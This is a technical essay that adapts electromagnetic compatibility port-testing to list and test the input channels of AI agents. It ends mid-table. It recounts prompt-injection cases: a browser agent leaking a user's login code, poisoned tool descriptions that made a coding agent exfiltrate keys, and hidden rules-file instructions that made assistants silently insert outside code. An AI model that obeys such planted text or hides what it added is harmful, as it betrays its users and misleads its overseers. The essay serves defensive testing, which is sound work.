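# Unintended input channels in AI agents, and how to test for them

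## How information reaches an agent, and when an input is unintended

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its outputs become actions such as searching the web, editing files, sending email and running programs. Each output depends on the model's context, which is the full sequence of text, images or audio it receives before producing that output. A channel is any route by which information from outside the model reaches that context. Designers include some channels on purpose, such as the box where the user types a request. Others come with the tools, and through them a file name or a comment under an article can change what the agent does. An unintended input channel is one that affects the agent's actions in a way the designers did not mean to allow. Makers of electronic equipment have a similar problem with stray interference. Part of their discipline, electromagnetic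 compatibility (EMC), is listing every path by which interference can enter a device and testing the device against each.

In a typical case from August 2025, described in *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib tested Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. (Both work for Brave, which makes a rival browser.) They opened a Reddit post and clicked the button that asks for a summary of the page. One comment, behind a spoiler tag, contained instructions, and the agent followed them. It looked up the user's email address, had Perplexity send a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail, and posted the address and code as a reply to the comment. Newer agents have the same weakness. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reports that a researcher who asked a coding agent to summarise a web page got it to run the page author's code in up to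 80% of attempts.

### One turn of the loop

The harness is the software around the model that assembles its context and carries out its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose the user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

1. The sequence opens with a system message, then descriptions of the tools the model may call, then general instructions. Some of the tool descriptions can come from outside programs that the user has connected.
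2. The harness adds messages of its own: what the agent may do with files and the network, any standing instructions it finds in the user's configuration, and a note of the current folder and command shell. The user's request goes last.
3. A server turns all of this into tokens, which are integers standing for pieces of text, and the model produces new tokens from that single sequence. They form either a final answer or a tool call. Here they form a call, a command that prints the README.
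4. The harness runs the command and appends both the call and the text of the README to the end of the sequence. Everything earlier stays exactly as it was.
5. The model runs again on the longer sequence, and the cycle repeats until it produces a message with no tool call in it.

One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, and the user's next request includes the whole history. When the sequence grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter one that includes an encrypted item a tester outside OpenAI cannot read. In other harnesses, the sequence also includes notes from earlier sessions (memory) and documents that a search system retrieves from a store.

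Each item in the Codex sequence has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The note about the current folder has the user role, so the folder name has the same label as the user's own request, even though it may well have come from whoever published the project.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write the loop down compactly. The context at step $t$ is

$$H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1}),$$

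where $T_u$ is the user's task, the $A$ are past actions and the $O$ are past observations, meaning whatever the tools returned. The agent then draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on $H_t$. A web page that the agent reads at step 3 therefore stays among the conditions for every later action, unless the harness removes it. It also has an indirect effect, because a changed action at step 4 brings back different observations at step 5.

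### Why instructions and data mix

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases that take SQL commands. Attackers used to type SQL commands into web forms, and careless programs passed them to the database, which ran them. The solution was the parameterised query, in which the programmer fixes the command in advance and leaves blanks for the input. The database engine treats whatever fills the blanks as a value, even if it looks like a command. A language model has no equivalent of these blanks. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and it has to infer which are instructions and which are data.

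The labels on the items help with that inference but don't settle it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations to estimate which role it assigns to each token. They ran a short conversation about gardening through the open model gpt-oss-20b. For text in the style of the model's own reasoning, the classifiers' average score for the reasoning role was 85% with the correct label, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in the user's label, which should have made all of it register as user text. Style outweighed the label, and they found the same pattern in other models.

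How much of this could better training fix? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove a limit. A standard model turns each token into a vector, and the word "send" gets the same vector whether the user typed it or a web page contained it. Imagine an ideal judge who has only the model's internal representation of some text and must guess whether its source was trusted or untrusted, each being equally likely. The judge's error rate is

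$$P_e^\star = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for two identical distributions of representations to 1 for two that never overlap. Any overlap means some error. Training cannot close the gap with certainty either, since it covers finitely many phrasings of a message and the possible phrasings have no end. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside this shared pipeline can guarantee that untrusted text never gains control.

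The result depends on the overlap, which is obvious for the initial vectors but is an assumption for the deeper layers, where context has already altered the vectors. The measurement behind that assumption compares system prompts with chat messages, which differ in subject and style as well as in origin. The theorem rules out a guarantee but does not give a failure rate, so a model that almost never errs would be consistent with it. It also does not apply to systems that enforce the separation somewhere else, such as in a separate program that authorises tool calls.

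A model can also have a built-in marker. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the vector of every token that the harness has classed as data, so the same word has different representations as instruction and as data from the first layer on. On a test that plants an unrelated instruction in either the instruction or the data part of the input, ASIDE models scored 12 to 44 percentage points higher than ordinary models at separating the two. But on one set of planted attacks, the average success rate fell only from 45.6% to 28.1%. The marker identifies which text is data, but how the model treats that text still depends on training, and the harness must first class the text correctly.

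### Three failures

An agent can end up following instructions in content that it should only use as information. In the Comet case, the Reddit comment was part of the page, so it could legitimately affect the summary, but it should not have determined which websites the agent opened next. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the aim as a model that can learn facts from untrusted content, although nothing in that content can alter its goals, its permissions or the rules on which tools it may use. A blanket rule against following any instructions found during a task would be simpler, but it would break useful products. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that tool descriptions and add-on skills work by giving an agent new instructions, and that users often specify a task loosely and expect the agent to discover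 the rest.

Content can also affect an agent's decisions when it should make no difference. Pant and colleagues propose as an ideal that if two versions of an untrusted text have the same meaning for the task, the agent should be equally likely to refuse, authorise a tool or write to memory under both. Encoding, spelling tricks and meaningless added strings should not change these probabilities. Harmless software also produces such variations. Bolin mentions a bug that made Codex list its tools in an inconsistent order, which the team cared about because it prevented caching and so made requests more expensive. The order of a tool list carries no information about the user's task, so any effect on the agent's choices would be a fault, and reading the text for suspicious content would not reveal it.

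An agent can also have an input channel that nobody listed. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two AI assistants an algebra quiz in two PDF versions that looked the same on the page. One version had a sixth problem in its text layer, the machine-readable text that software extracts separately from what a person sees. Both assistants solved the sixth problem only when given that version, and both noted in their answers that it was not on the visible page. They ignored other hidden requests, including one to identify themselves. With one run per assistant and version, the experiment can't estimate how often this happens, but it shows that the channel exists. A teacher who had proofread the printout would not have known about it.

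Small pieces of software between the source and the model determine how much of the source's content reaches the model. For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions to AI assistants, most of them invisible to a human visitor. Four reached the model. The text extractor kept the words on the page, including those hidden by styling, but dropped the two instructions in an HTML comment and an image description. Another extractor might keep those. Even a complete list of input channels may not stay complete. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that agents choose sources and tools while they run, so the configuration in use can differ from the one that testers examined.

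### Influence, and the part of it that designers permit

Showing that content affected an agent requires a comparison. Inspecting the content is not enough because, as *AgentSentry* (2026) notes, the same action may be a legitimate continuation of the user's request or be caused by something in a tool result. Searching the action for copied text also misses some cases. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) covers sources that influence the decision to act even though none of their text appears in the action.

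Influence, then, is the change in the probabilities of an agent's actions when one channel's content changes and all else stays fixed. For an action $a$, it is the difference between

$$P(a \mid \text{task}, c) \quad \text{and} \quad P(a \mid \text{task}, c'),$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are two versions of the content and "task" stands for everything else in the context. The definition needs probabilities because harnesses usually sample the model's output, and the same context can lead to different actions on different runs. Suppose a shop's agent must either answer a customer or issue a refund. If it issues the refund in 40% of runs with one version of a product page and in 10% with another, the influence of that change on the refund is 30 percentage points.

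This comparison can be made in practice, at least for one decision at a time. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) uses a simulated retail service with 114 tasks and 16 tools. It replays the same earlier steps, swaps a single tool return, and scores every candidate action at the next decision point. The result depends on the choice of $c'$. *Ghost in the Agent* substitutes a neutral placeholder, such as a message that the search found nothing, which tests whether the content mattered at all, whereas a paraphrase would test only whether the wording mattered.

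A channel the agent is meant to read should influence its output. If search results had no influence, for example, the agent would give the same answer whatever it found. Pant and colleagues observe that forbidding all influence from untrusted input would rule out ordinary question answering. Permitted influence is the influence a channel is supposed to have. For instance, if a retrieved price goes up, the quoted total should go up with it.

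He and colleagues give an example of the largest possible permitted influence. The user tells the agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, and Bob otherwise. Switching the page from English to another language should move the probability of writing to Alice from one to zero, but nothing on the page should make the agent write to Carol. A large measured influence may therefore be correct behaviour while a small one is a serious fault, so a tester cannot judge an influence by its size alone. He and colleagues try to solve this by using as a baseline an idealised version of the observations, which keeps their evidence but removes their power to steer the agent. The "control effect" on a tool call is then the log of its probability with the real observations minus the log of its probability with the idealised ones. This is a good definition, but someone still has to decide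 what counts as evidence and what counts as steering when constructing the baseline. They treat the baseline as a concept to approximate, and they exclude tasks such as "Complete the to-do list in this file", where the user intends the file's contents to determine what the agent does.

Testers therefore need to write down what each input is permitted to influence before they run any test. In Howard's quiz, the user asked for a complete answer sheet for the attached file, and one assistant explained that it had included the hidden problem for completeness. Howard counts this as untrusted content enlarging the job, but someone else could call it thoroughness. Without a prior statement of what the text layer may change, there is no way to settle which reading is right.

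Such a statement can be quite specific. *Secure-CUA* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer through its screen, gives a rule it calls bounded endorsement. When the agent has to copy a review into a description field, trusted context fixes the operation (typing) and the destination (that field), and the review supplies only the text to type. A tester can therefore check that no version of the review changes the field or adds a second action. The rule doesn't specify which text is acceptable inside the field. He and colleagues count tampering with the arguments of an authorised call as a separate type of attack, and generally the harder one to stop.

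### Attacks and accidents

In testing, a disturbance is content that a tester applies to a system to see whether it misbehaves. Some disturbances imitate attacks such as indirect prompt injection, which puts instructions in content an agent will read so that the agent follows them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found live websites hiding text meant to push agents into cryptocurrency payments. Other disturbances imitate ordinary mishaps, such as a tool that returns half a record or contradicts what it returned a minute earlier.

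Attacks and accidents can come through the same channel. A shop's product feed may contain a planted instruction one day and lack a price the next, and the harness adds the feed to the context in the same way both times. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions won't detect the missing price, so a channel that passes a test against attackers may still be open to accidents. For the agent's owner, the cause of a prohibited action, such as a payment to the wrong account, often matters less than the action itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies its requirements to prohibited actions whether they arise from outside manipulation, the model's own errors or misaligned objectives.

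## How electromagnetic compatibility engineers find and test coupling paths

EMC engineers keep devices working when they share a building, a power supply or the surrounding air with other devices. An interference problem has three parts: a source that gives off electromagnetic energy, a victim that malfunctions because of it, and a coupling path, which is the physical route from one to the other. Missouri S&T's *The Three Elements of an EMC Problem* lists sources including lamp dimmers, arc welders, lightning and solar flares. Safari Books Online's *Interference coupling mechanisms* points out that there is no EMC problem if any of the three parts is missing, so an engineer can reduce the source's emissions, block the path or make the victim less susceptible. Engineers can't control sources such as lightning or a neighbour's radio, so much of their work goes into the path and the victim.

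### Four kinds of coupling

According to LearnEMC's *EMC Question of the Week* (2025), energy can get from a source to a victim in only four ways.

Conducted coupling happens when two circuits share a wire. Hubing (2024), in *EM Coupling Mechanisms*, gives the example of lights that flicker when a large appliance starts. The appliance draws a heavy current through wiring that also feeds the lights. That wiring has some resistance, so the voltage left for the lights drops. The same thing happens on a small scale inside electronics. Suppose two circuits share a return wire with a resistance of 0.1 ohms, and every other component is 50 ohms. The fraction of the first circuit's signal that turns up in the second is roughly

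$$\frac{R_{\text{shared}}}{R_{\text{load 1}}} \times \frac{R_{\text{load 2}}}{R_{\text{source 2}} + R_{\text{load 2}}} = \frac{0.1}{50} \times \frac{50}{100} = 0.001,$$

so a 5-volt signal in one circuit puts 5 millivolts of noise into the other.

In capacitive coupling, a changing voltage on one conductor moves charge in a nearby one through the electric field between them, so the two need no shared wire. A guitarist who touches the bare tip of a cable plugged into an amplifier hears a hum, because the human body picks up the electric field of the mains wiring in the walls. In one of Hubing's examples, two 16 cm wires run 3 mm apart, and at 50 MHz about 1% of the signal on one appears on the other. Doubling the gap to 6 mm cuts that by only about a third.

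Inductive coupling works through a magnetic field. A wireless phone charger is designed to use it. Alternating current in the pad creates a changing magnetic field, which drives a current through a coil in the phone. Any loop of wire can act as that coil, including one a designer made by accident when routing a cable. The induced voltage grows with the strength of the field, its frequency and the area of the loop.

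In radiated coupling, the source and the victim act as antennas, often at some distance from each other. For example, an older mobile phone can make a nearby loudspeaker buzz just before a call comes in.

Real paths often combine these. The US Department of Defense's *Requirements for the Control of Electromagnetic Interference Characteristics of Subsystems and Equipment* (2026), a military standard that engineers call MIL-STD-461H, notes that equipment generally picks up radiated interference through its cables rather than its case. The cable acts as an antenna, and the interference then travels along it like any other current. Above about 1 GHz, openings in the case become the main way in. An ordinary circuit diagram doesn't show these paths. It has no symbol for the gap under a lid, and it shows a sensor cable only as a connection to a sensor.

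### Why the case counts as an input

An immunity test applies a set disturbance to equipment and checks whether it still works as specified. A tester can't recreate every path that interference could take through a factory, but each path has to enter the equipment somewhere, so the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes worldwide standards for electrical products, organises its immunity tests around those points of entry. The rules for factories are in IEC's *Electromagnetic compatibility (EMC)* (2016), better known as IEC 61000-6-2. European standards bodies have adopted it, and BSI's *Electromagnetic compatibility (EMC)* (2019) is the British edition.

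IEC 61000-6-2 is a generic standard, meaning that it applies to any electrical equipment for industrial locations that has no more specific standard. The details of each test, such as the generator and the set-up, are in a series of basic standards, so a committee can change the level required for industrial equipment without rewriting the test procedures.

IEC defines a port as a particular interface that "couples this equipment with or is influenced by the external electromagnetic environment". This includes the sockets for power and signal cables, as well as the physical boundary of the equipment, usually its case, which the standard calls the enclosure port. The case counts as a port even though nobody designed it as an input and its maker may well have intended it to keep things out, because radio waves can pass through it and a person carrying static charge can touch it and send a spark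 into the metal. If IEC had defined a port as a connector, a manufacturer could have tested every port without testing how the equipment responds to a spark on its case.

Output cables also count as possible paths for interference, because a wire conducts in both directions even if the designer meant the signal to go only one way. A signal port is any place where a signal-carrying cable attaches, and IEC's examples include outputs and control lines as well as inputs.

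### What equipment has to withstand

The standard sets requirements port by port. Each entry gives a phenomenon, a level and a criterion for passing. For the enclosure port, the main entries are:

- a radio-frequency field of 10 volts per metre (V/m) at frequencies from 80 to 1000 MHz;
- a radio-frequency field of 3 V/m from 1.4 to 6 GHz;
- electrostatic discharge, the familiar static spark, at 4 kilovolts when the generator touches the equipment and 8 kilovolts when the spark jumps through air.

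10 V/m is roughly the field a metre from a handheld two-way radio. Equipment with parts that respond to magnetism must also withstand a field of 30 amperes per metre at mains frequency.

The effect of a disturbance depends on how it varies as well as how strong it is. In both radio tests, the strength of the wave rises and falls a thousand times a second because, as the Department of Defense explains, the variation in a radio signal usually does more harm than the signal itself. A circuit that is too slow to follow the wave may still follow its rise and fall, and many devices that ignore a steady wave react to a varying one. An early edition of the military standard required testers to use whichever pattern of variation was worst for the equipment, but usually nobody knew which that was. The current edition prescribes one fairly severe pattern for everyone, which gives up some coverage so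 that different laboratories can carry out the test in the same way.

The IEC chose levels meant to give adequate immunity in industrial locations, leaving out extreme cases that could happen anywhere but rarely do. The levels represent ordinary surroundings, not a deliberate electromagnetic attack, and a handheld transmitter right next to the equipment can exceed them. The two radio tests also leave out frequencies between 1 and 1.4 GHz, and the standard requires no tests at frequencies for which it sets no requirement. A pass therefore shows only that the equipment met the requirements for particular disturbances at particular levels, and a buyer who expects unusual conditions has to ask for more testing.

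### What counts as a pass

A single standard covers products as different as welding machines and weighing scales, so it cannot specify in detail what "working" means for each. The IEC gives three general criteria, and the manufacturer turns them into specific ones for its product.

- **Criterion A:** the equipment keeps operating as intended during and after the test. A scale goes on showing the right weight, within a margin that the manufacturer has stated.
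- **Criterion B:** performance may get worse during the test, but the equipment works as intended afterwards, and neither its operating state nor its stored data may change. The scale's display may scramble for a moment, but the scale must not switch from kilograms to pounds or lose its calibration.
- **Criterion C:** the equipment may stop working for a while, as long as it recovers by itself or someone can restore it with the controls. The scale may go blank until an operator presses the reset button.

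The radio-field tests require criterion A and the static-spark tests require criterion B. This makes sense because a factory may have radio fields all day, while a spark is over almost at once. The same momentary glitch can therefore be a failure in a radio-field test but acceptable in a static-spark test.

The manufacturer's criteria go into the test report. If the manufacturer has stated no minimum performance, the tester can work one out from the product's documentation and what a user could reasonably expect. Otherwise, a vague specification would be very easy to meet. A manufacturer that uses its own definition of acceptable performance must say so in the user documentation and supply the definition on request.

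Equipment that becomes dangerous or unsafe because of a test fails that test, regardless of the three criteria and however well it recovers. But IEC puts safety outside the scope of the standard, and passing immunity tests cannot prove that equipment is safe.

### Rules for a fair test

Equipment can be more susceptible in some operating modes than in others, so the IEC tells testers to use the mode they expect to be most susceptible. They may run short preliminary tests to find it. They also vary the configuration to make the equipment as susceptible as possible, within the limits of normal use and installation. If the manual specifies an external filter, the tester fits one.

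The mode most vulnerable to interference may last only a few seconds. The Department of Defense describes radars that could not complete their start-up check on the deck of an aircraft carrier. During the check, the radar sends a very faint signal from one element of its antenna and tries to detect it with another, but the strong signals on deck interfere. Operators can postpone the check until after launch, when the surrounding signals are weaker. A tester who waited until the radar was running normally would have missed the problem.

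IEC also requires a written reason for each test that a tester leaves out as inappropriate. For example, a battery-powered device has no mains cable, so no mains test applies. If a device has dozens of similar sockets, the tester can pick a sample that covers all the types, and then explains the choice in the report. A later reader can then tell a deliberate omission from an oversight, and can reconsider the omission if someone uses the equipment in a new way.

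Finally, testers apply disturbances one at a time, in any order they like. If a device fails while a radio transmitter and a spark generator are both running, testers can't tell which caused the failure. Tests are slow, so it is tempting to combine them. *MIL-STD-461H*, an article in *In Compliance Magazine* by a member of the working group behind the military standard, criticizes laboratories that clamped their injection probe around several bundles of cables at once to save time. The 2026 edition of the standard now tells them to place it around a "single" bundle. Testing disturbances one at a time leaves combinations untested, though they are common in factories.

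### Finding the threshold

A pass or fail result doesn't show how close the equipment came to the other result. When equipment misbehaves in a military test, MIL-STD-461H therefore requires the tester to find its threshold of susceptibility, the lowest level of the disturbance that makes it misbehave. The Department of Defense prescribes the following steps.

1. Reduce the interference until the equipment recovers.
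2. At frequencies above 1 GHz, search in smaller and smaller steps for the frequency at which the equipment fails most easily.
3. Reduce the interference by another 6 decibels, which halves its strength.
4. Raise it gradually until the fault comes back. The level at that point is the threshold.
5. Record the threshold, the range of frequencies over which the fault occurs, and the frequency and level of greatest susceptibility.

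The tester records the level at which the fault returns as the field rises, because a circuit that has already failed may keep failing at a level too low to have caused the fault. This is called hysteresis, which means that a system's response depends on its recent state. Suppose a device fails at 10 V/m and recovers only when the field drops to 6 V/m. The tester lowers the field to 3 V/m and raises it again, and the fault returns at 8 V/m, which is the threshold. Some testers used to save time by stopping after the first step and recording the recovery level, which here would have given 6 V/m. Starting from a healthy state and approaching from below also makes different laboratories more likely to get the same result.

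Equipment fails if its susceptibility threshold is below the required limit. Testing only at the limit is not enough, because there are documented cases of equipment that worked at the limit and failed below it. The military standard therefore requires equipment to perform properly at every level up to the limit. Some of the equipment that failed had automatic gain control, a circuit that reduces sensitivity when a strong signal arrives, and a weaker signal might not trigger that protection. A stronger disturbance is usually a harder test, but an engineer has to check that it is.

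To search across frequencies, the tester raises the signal generator's frequency in small steps, because a device may react only within a narrow band. Each step lasts at least three seconds, or longer if the equipment is slow to respond. Some devices are vulnerable only at the instant when they read a sensor, so a fast sweep could pass the critical frequency between two readings. In one laboratory, a stepped scan from 2 MHz to 18 GHz took 168 minutes for a single orientation of the radio wave. An overdriven amplifier also produces multiples of the chosen frequency, so the tester has to check that the equipment isn't reacting to one of those instead.

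### Why the standard explains itself

An appendix to MIL-STD-461H gives the reasons for these steps. It repeats each general requirement with a discussion, and also discusses the detailed tests. It includes advice on applying the requirements and lessons from past projects. The appendix is not binding. The Department of Defense includes it so that users understand the intent of the requirements, buyers can adapt them to their own equipment, and testers can write detailed procedures from general ones.

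Misreading a rule can lead to needless requirements. In Compliance Magazine describes a satellite with a main supply of about 28 volts, from which one group of equipment made its own 12-volt supply. The companies assembling the satellite insisted on applying the test for main power inputs to the 12-volt inputs as well, without asking what the test was for. That test adds a ripple to the supply voltage, and its limits are based on 28-volt lines. The 12-volt inputs therefore had to cope with swings between 9.2 and 14.8 volts, though there was no reason to expect swings that large in orbit. The 2026 edition adds a sentence to exclude such cases. According to the magazine, that edition contains no new requirements, and most of its changes aim to stop people from misunderstanding or evading the old ones.

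### Limits on what devices give off

EMC covers emissions as well as immunity. Any device can be a source of interference, so standards limit emissions, the electromagnetic energy that equipment sends out along its cables or through the air. Emissions were the earlier concern. IEC's *Electromagnetic compatibility* (2001) traces the IEC's work in the field to a committee on radio interference set up in 1934, whose main concern was to protect broadcasts. MIL-STD-461H has 6 emission requirements and 13 susceptibility requirements.

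In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits the emissions of commercial digital devices but does not regulate their immunity. For a device meant for homes, the limit between 30 and 88 MHz is 100 microvolts per metre at a distance of 3 metres. Factory equipment has to withstand a field 100,000 times as strong at 80 MHz. The emission limit is so much lower because it protects radio receivers, which have to pick out very faint signals, while the immunity requirement is meant to keep factory equipment working near transmitters that deliberately emit strong ones.

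An emission test is the reverse of an immunity test. The tester first measures the background with the equipment switched off, then runs the equipment in the mode that produces the most emissions and measures them. The military standard requires the background in a shielded room to be no more than half the limit, because otherwise the tester couldn't separate the equipment's emissions from the background.

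The same agent can be a victim and then a source. The Comet browser agent read a planted comment on Reddit and then posted a reply that other agents might read.

### A worked example

An imaginary controller, housed in a small box, reads a temperature sensor and starts a cooling pump when a tank gets too warm. It runs on 24 volts of direct current. Three cables enter the box: the supply, the sensor cable and the control line to the pump. Each cable connection is a port, and the case counts as a fourth. The controller has no mains power port, so the tests for mains ports do not apply.

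The manufacturer now writes down what the criteria mean for this product. Under criterion A, the temperature reading must stay within 1 °C of the true value during the disturbance, and the pump must run exactly when it should. Under criterion B, the reading may jump during the disturbance, but the pump must not start or stop because of it, and the stored temperature setting must not change.

The example's levels for the case come from IEC 61000-6-2. Its levels for the cables come from a range of industrial starters and connecting modules by Schneider Electric, which withstands bursts (rapid series of pulses, like those from sparking switch contacts) of 2 kilovolts at its power connectors and 1 kilovolt at its digital and analogue connectors. Schneider Electric tested that range against product standards, so the cable levels are realistic substitutes for the generic standard's figures. The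 choice of criterion B for the bursts is also part of the example.

| Port | Disturbance | Level | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Radio field, 80 to 1000 MHz | 10 V/m | A |
| Case | Radio field, 1.4 to 6 GHz | 3 V/m | A |
| Case | Static spark | 4 kV by contact, 8 kV through air | B |
| Case | Magnetic field at mains frequency | 30 A/m | Not tested: no parts respond to magnetic fields |
| 24-volt supply | Burst | 2 kV | B |
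| Sensor cable | Burst | 1 kV | B |
| Pump control line | Burst | 1 kV | B |

A full plan would have more rows for the cables, including one for surges, which are single large pulses from lightning or heavy switching. A real controller might also come under a standard for its type of product, which would replace the generic standard. iTeh Standards' *Electrical equipment for measurement, control and laboratory use* describes one such standard, IEC 61326-1.

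Next the tester looks for the controller's most susceptible mode. The tester runs the test with the tank just below the temperature at which the pump starts, because this is a normal state for the controller and a small error in the reading is enough to start the pump. With a cold tank, the pump would correctly stay off even if the reading were wrong by several degrees.

Suppose that during the first test, at 160 MHz and 10 V/m, the reading climbs by 3 °C and the pump starts, so the controller fails criterion A. The tester follows the threshold procedure and gets 8 V/m, which means the design misses the requirement by a modest amount. The table doesn't show the coupling path, because the field reached the case and all three cables at once. To find out which of them picked it up, the engineers swap the sensor cable for a shielded one, which has a conducting layer around its wires. The fault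 disappears, so the sensor cable was acting as the antenna.

Suppose the controller freezes with the pump off during the static-spark test and restarts a minute later. The controller fails criterion B because its operating state changed. If the tank could overheat dangerously in that minute, the controller would fail even a test that required only criterion C.

When the controller passes every row, the result applies only to the version tested. The Department of Defense warns that a change to hardware or software puts a qualification in doubt until the maker either shows by analysis that the change makes no real difference or repeats some of the tests. It has found that production equipment sometimes does worse than the version that passed, often after small changes that made it easier to manufacture.

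## Listing every channel that reaches an agent

An engineer can count the temperature controller's ports, three cables and a case, by looking at it. A tester can find all of an agent's input channels by accounting for everything in its context, because outside information can affect the model's next output only by entering the context. A search in December 2026 found no published work that applies EMC practice to agents, so the table and procedure below are an adaptation that no standard supports.

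| Channel | What it is for | Who can write to it | Permitted influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | Stating the task | The user, and the author of anything the user pastes in | The task and its limits |
| System prompt | Setting the agent's job and rules | The developer, or the company that runs the agent | Every action |
| Tool descriptions | Explaining what each tool does and how to call it | Whoever publishes the tool | How the agent calls that tool |
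| Tool results | Reporting what a call returned | The tool's operator, and anyone whose data the tool returns | Facts the task needs |
| Retrieved documents | Supplying background | Anyone who can add to or edit the store | What an answer says, but not which tools run |
| Memory | Carrying facts and preferences between sessions | The agent, and indirectly anyone whose text it has read | Preferences the user has confirmed |
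| Configuration files | Giving standing instructions for a user or project | The user, colleagues, and authors of shared templates | Working habits, within the system prompt's rules |
| File names | Finding the right file | Whoever created, sent or renamed the file | Which file the agent opens |
| Screenshots and audio | Showing a screen or conveying speech | Anyone with content on the screen or a voice near the microphone | Where to click, and what the user asked for |
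| Metadata such as date and user name | Interpreting "tomorrow", addressing the user | Server clocks, account systems, people who choose their own display names | Dates and forms of address |
| Error messages | Explaining why a call failed | The tool's programmers, and any software between tool and agent | Whether to retry, change the call or report the failure |
| Messages from other agents | Passing on subtasks and their results | The other agent, and indirectly anyone whose text it has read | The result of the subtask |
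| Anything else in the context | Unknown | Unknown | None |

The last row corresponds to the enclosure port. It covers any input to the model that nobody planned, such as a notice inserted by software, stray formatting, or the order in which the harness lists the tools. Its permitted influence is "none" until somebody identifies the material and decides otherwise. The other entries in the permitted influence column are typical values, and each deployment needs its own.

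The entries in the third column are often surprising. Many websites let people type in their own user names, even though a user name looks like harmless data from the account system. Configuration files can also come from other people, even though they look like the user's own instructions. SC Media reports that programmers often share "rules files", which steer coding assistants, through online communities and project templates. Researchers at Pillar Security used invisible characters to hide instructions in such files. The assistants followed them, added an outside script to the code they were writing, and didn't mention it in their replies.

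### Tool descriptions

Users rarely see the descriptions of an agent's tools. Many agents get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting agents to outside software. A program called an MCP server provides one or more tools with a description of each, and the harness copies the descriptions into the context.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes two experiments with Cursor, a coding agent. In one, the researchers connected a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description also contained an instruction to read files that hold passwords and keys and pass their contents to the tool as an extra argument. Cursor followed the instruction. It asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window didn't show the whole argument, so the user couldn't see that it contained a key.

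In the other experiment, they also connected a trusted email tool and put a false rule about sending email in the adding tool's description. When the user asked Cursor to email a particular person, it sent the email to the attacker's address. The attack doesn't require the agent to call the adding tool, because the tool's description is in the context either way. A channel list therefore needs an entry for every connected tool, including those the agent never uses.

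These were demonstrations on one product in April 2025, without success rates, and current models may resist the same text. But the channel exists either way, because the harness has to give the model descriptions of its tools.

### The procedure

A complete list of channels has to come from recordings, because a design document shows only the inputs its designers had in mind. Making the list takes four steps.

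1. Record the full context of real runs. The place to do this is in the harness, just before it sends each request to the model. All of an agent's actions go through the harness, which makes it a natural point for logging, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry group of AI developers. The transcript on the user's screen is a poor substitute, as Cursor's approval window showed. The sample should include runs that go wrong, because some error messages appear only then. It should also include runs by an agent that has been in use for weeks, because a new agent has an empty memory.
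2. Label each span with its origin. A span is a continuous stretch of the context that came from one place. The harness should attach the label at the moment it adds the span, since it knows then which file or tool the text came from. Afterwards it is much harder. A browser usually loads a web page's scripts from explicit addresses, but an instruction in an agent's context has no such address, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out. Spans can also sit inside one another, as when an email quotes an earlier email by someone else.
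3. Trace who can write to that origin. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, sort possible attackers by their access. A member of the public can upload a file or publish a page that the agent later retrieves. An insider can edit the company's knowledge base, a software supplier can alter a plugin, and someone on the spot can change what a camera or microphone picks up. A channel list should add the people and programs that mean no harm, such as a colleague who renames a folder.
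4. Flag spans with no owner. An owner is a person in the organisation who has decided what a channel may influence and who answers for that decision. The owner is usually not the writer. Strangers write most of the email an agent reads, but someone inside the company can still own the email channel.

Simple arithmetic helps with the last step. If a recorded context has $N_{\text{total}}$ tokens and the $i$-th labelled span has $N_i$, then

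$$N_{\text{unlabelled}} = N_{\text{total}} - \sum_i N_i.$$

The tester counts each token once, under its innermost label, including tokens from the model's own earlier outputs. Any remaining tokens go in the "anything else" row. This check finds unlabelled text, but it can't detect wrong labels and doesn't cover the order of the items.

The model's own outputs are hard to label. Suppose an agent reads an email and a web page and then writes a plan. Either source could have shaped any sentence of the plan, so the cautious choice is to give the plan both labels. After twenty steps, though, almost everything the model writes has every label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats separating sources inside a model as an open research problem.

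Some designs record where data came from outside the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes one called CaMeL, which converts the user's command into code in a restricted programming language and runs it in a special interpreter that tracks the source of each piece of data. A channel list can still be useful for an agent without such a design, because it only has to show who could have affected a span, and broad labels are enough for that.

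### An agent that books supplier meetings

A buyer at a furniture company might use an agent that reads the buyer's email, searches the web and books meetings with suppliers through an outside scheduling service. The developers' diagram shows three inputs: the buyer's requests, the mailbox and the web.

One morning the buyer asks the agent to set up a call next week with the timber company that wrote yesterday, and to check the company out first. The agent searches the mailbox, opens the message and the attached price list, looks the company up and reads its website. Then it checks the calendar and tries to book Tuesday at ten. The scheduling service returns an error because someone else has just taken the slot, so the agent books Wednesday. The recording of that run contains these channels:

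| | Channel | Who can write to it | What it may change |
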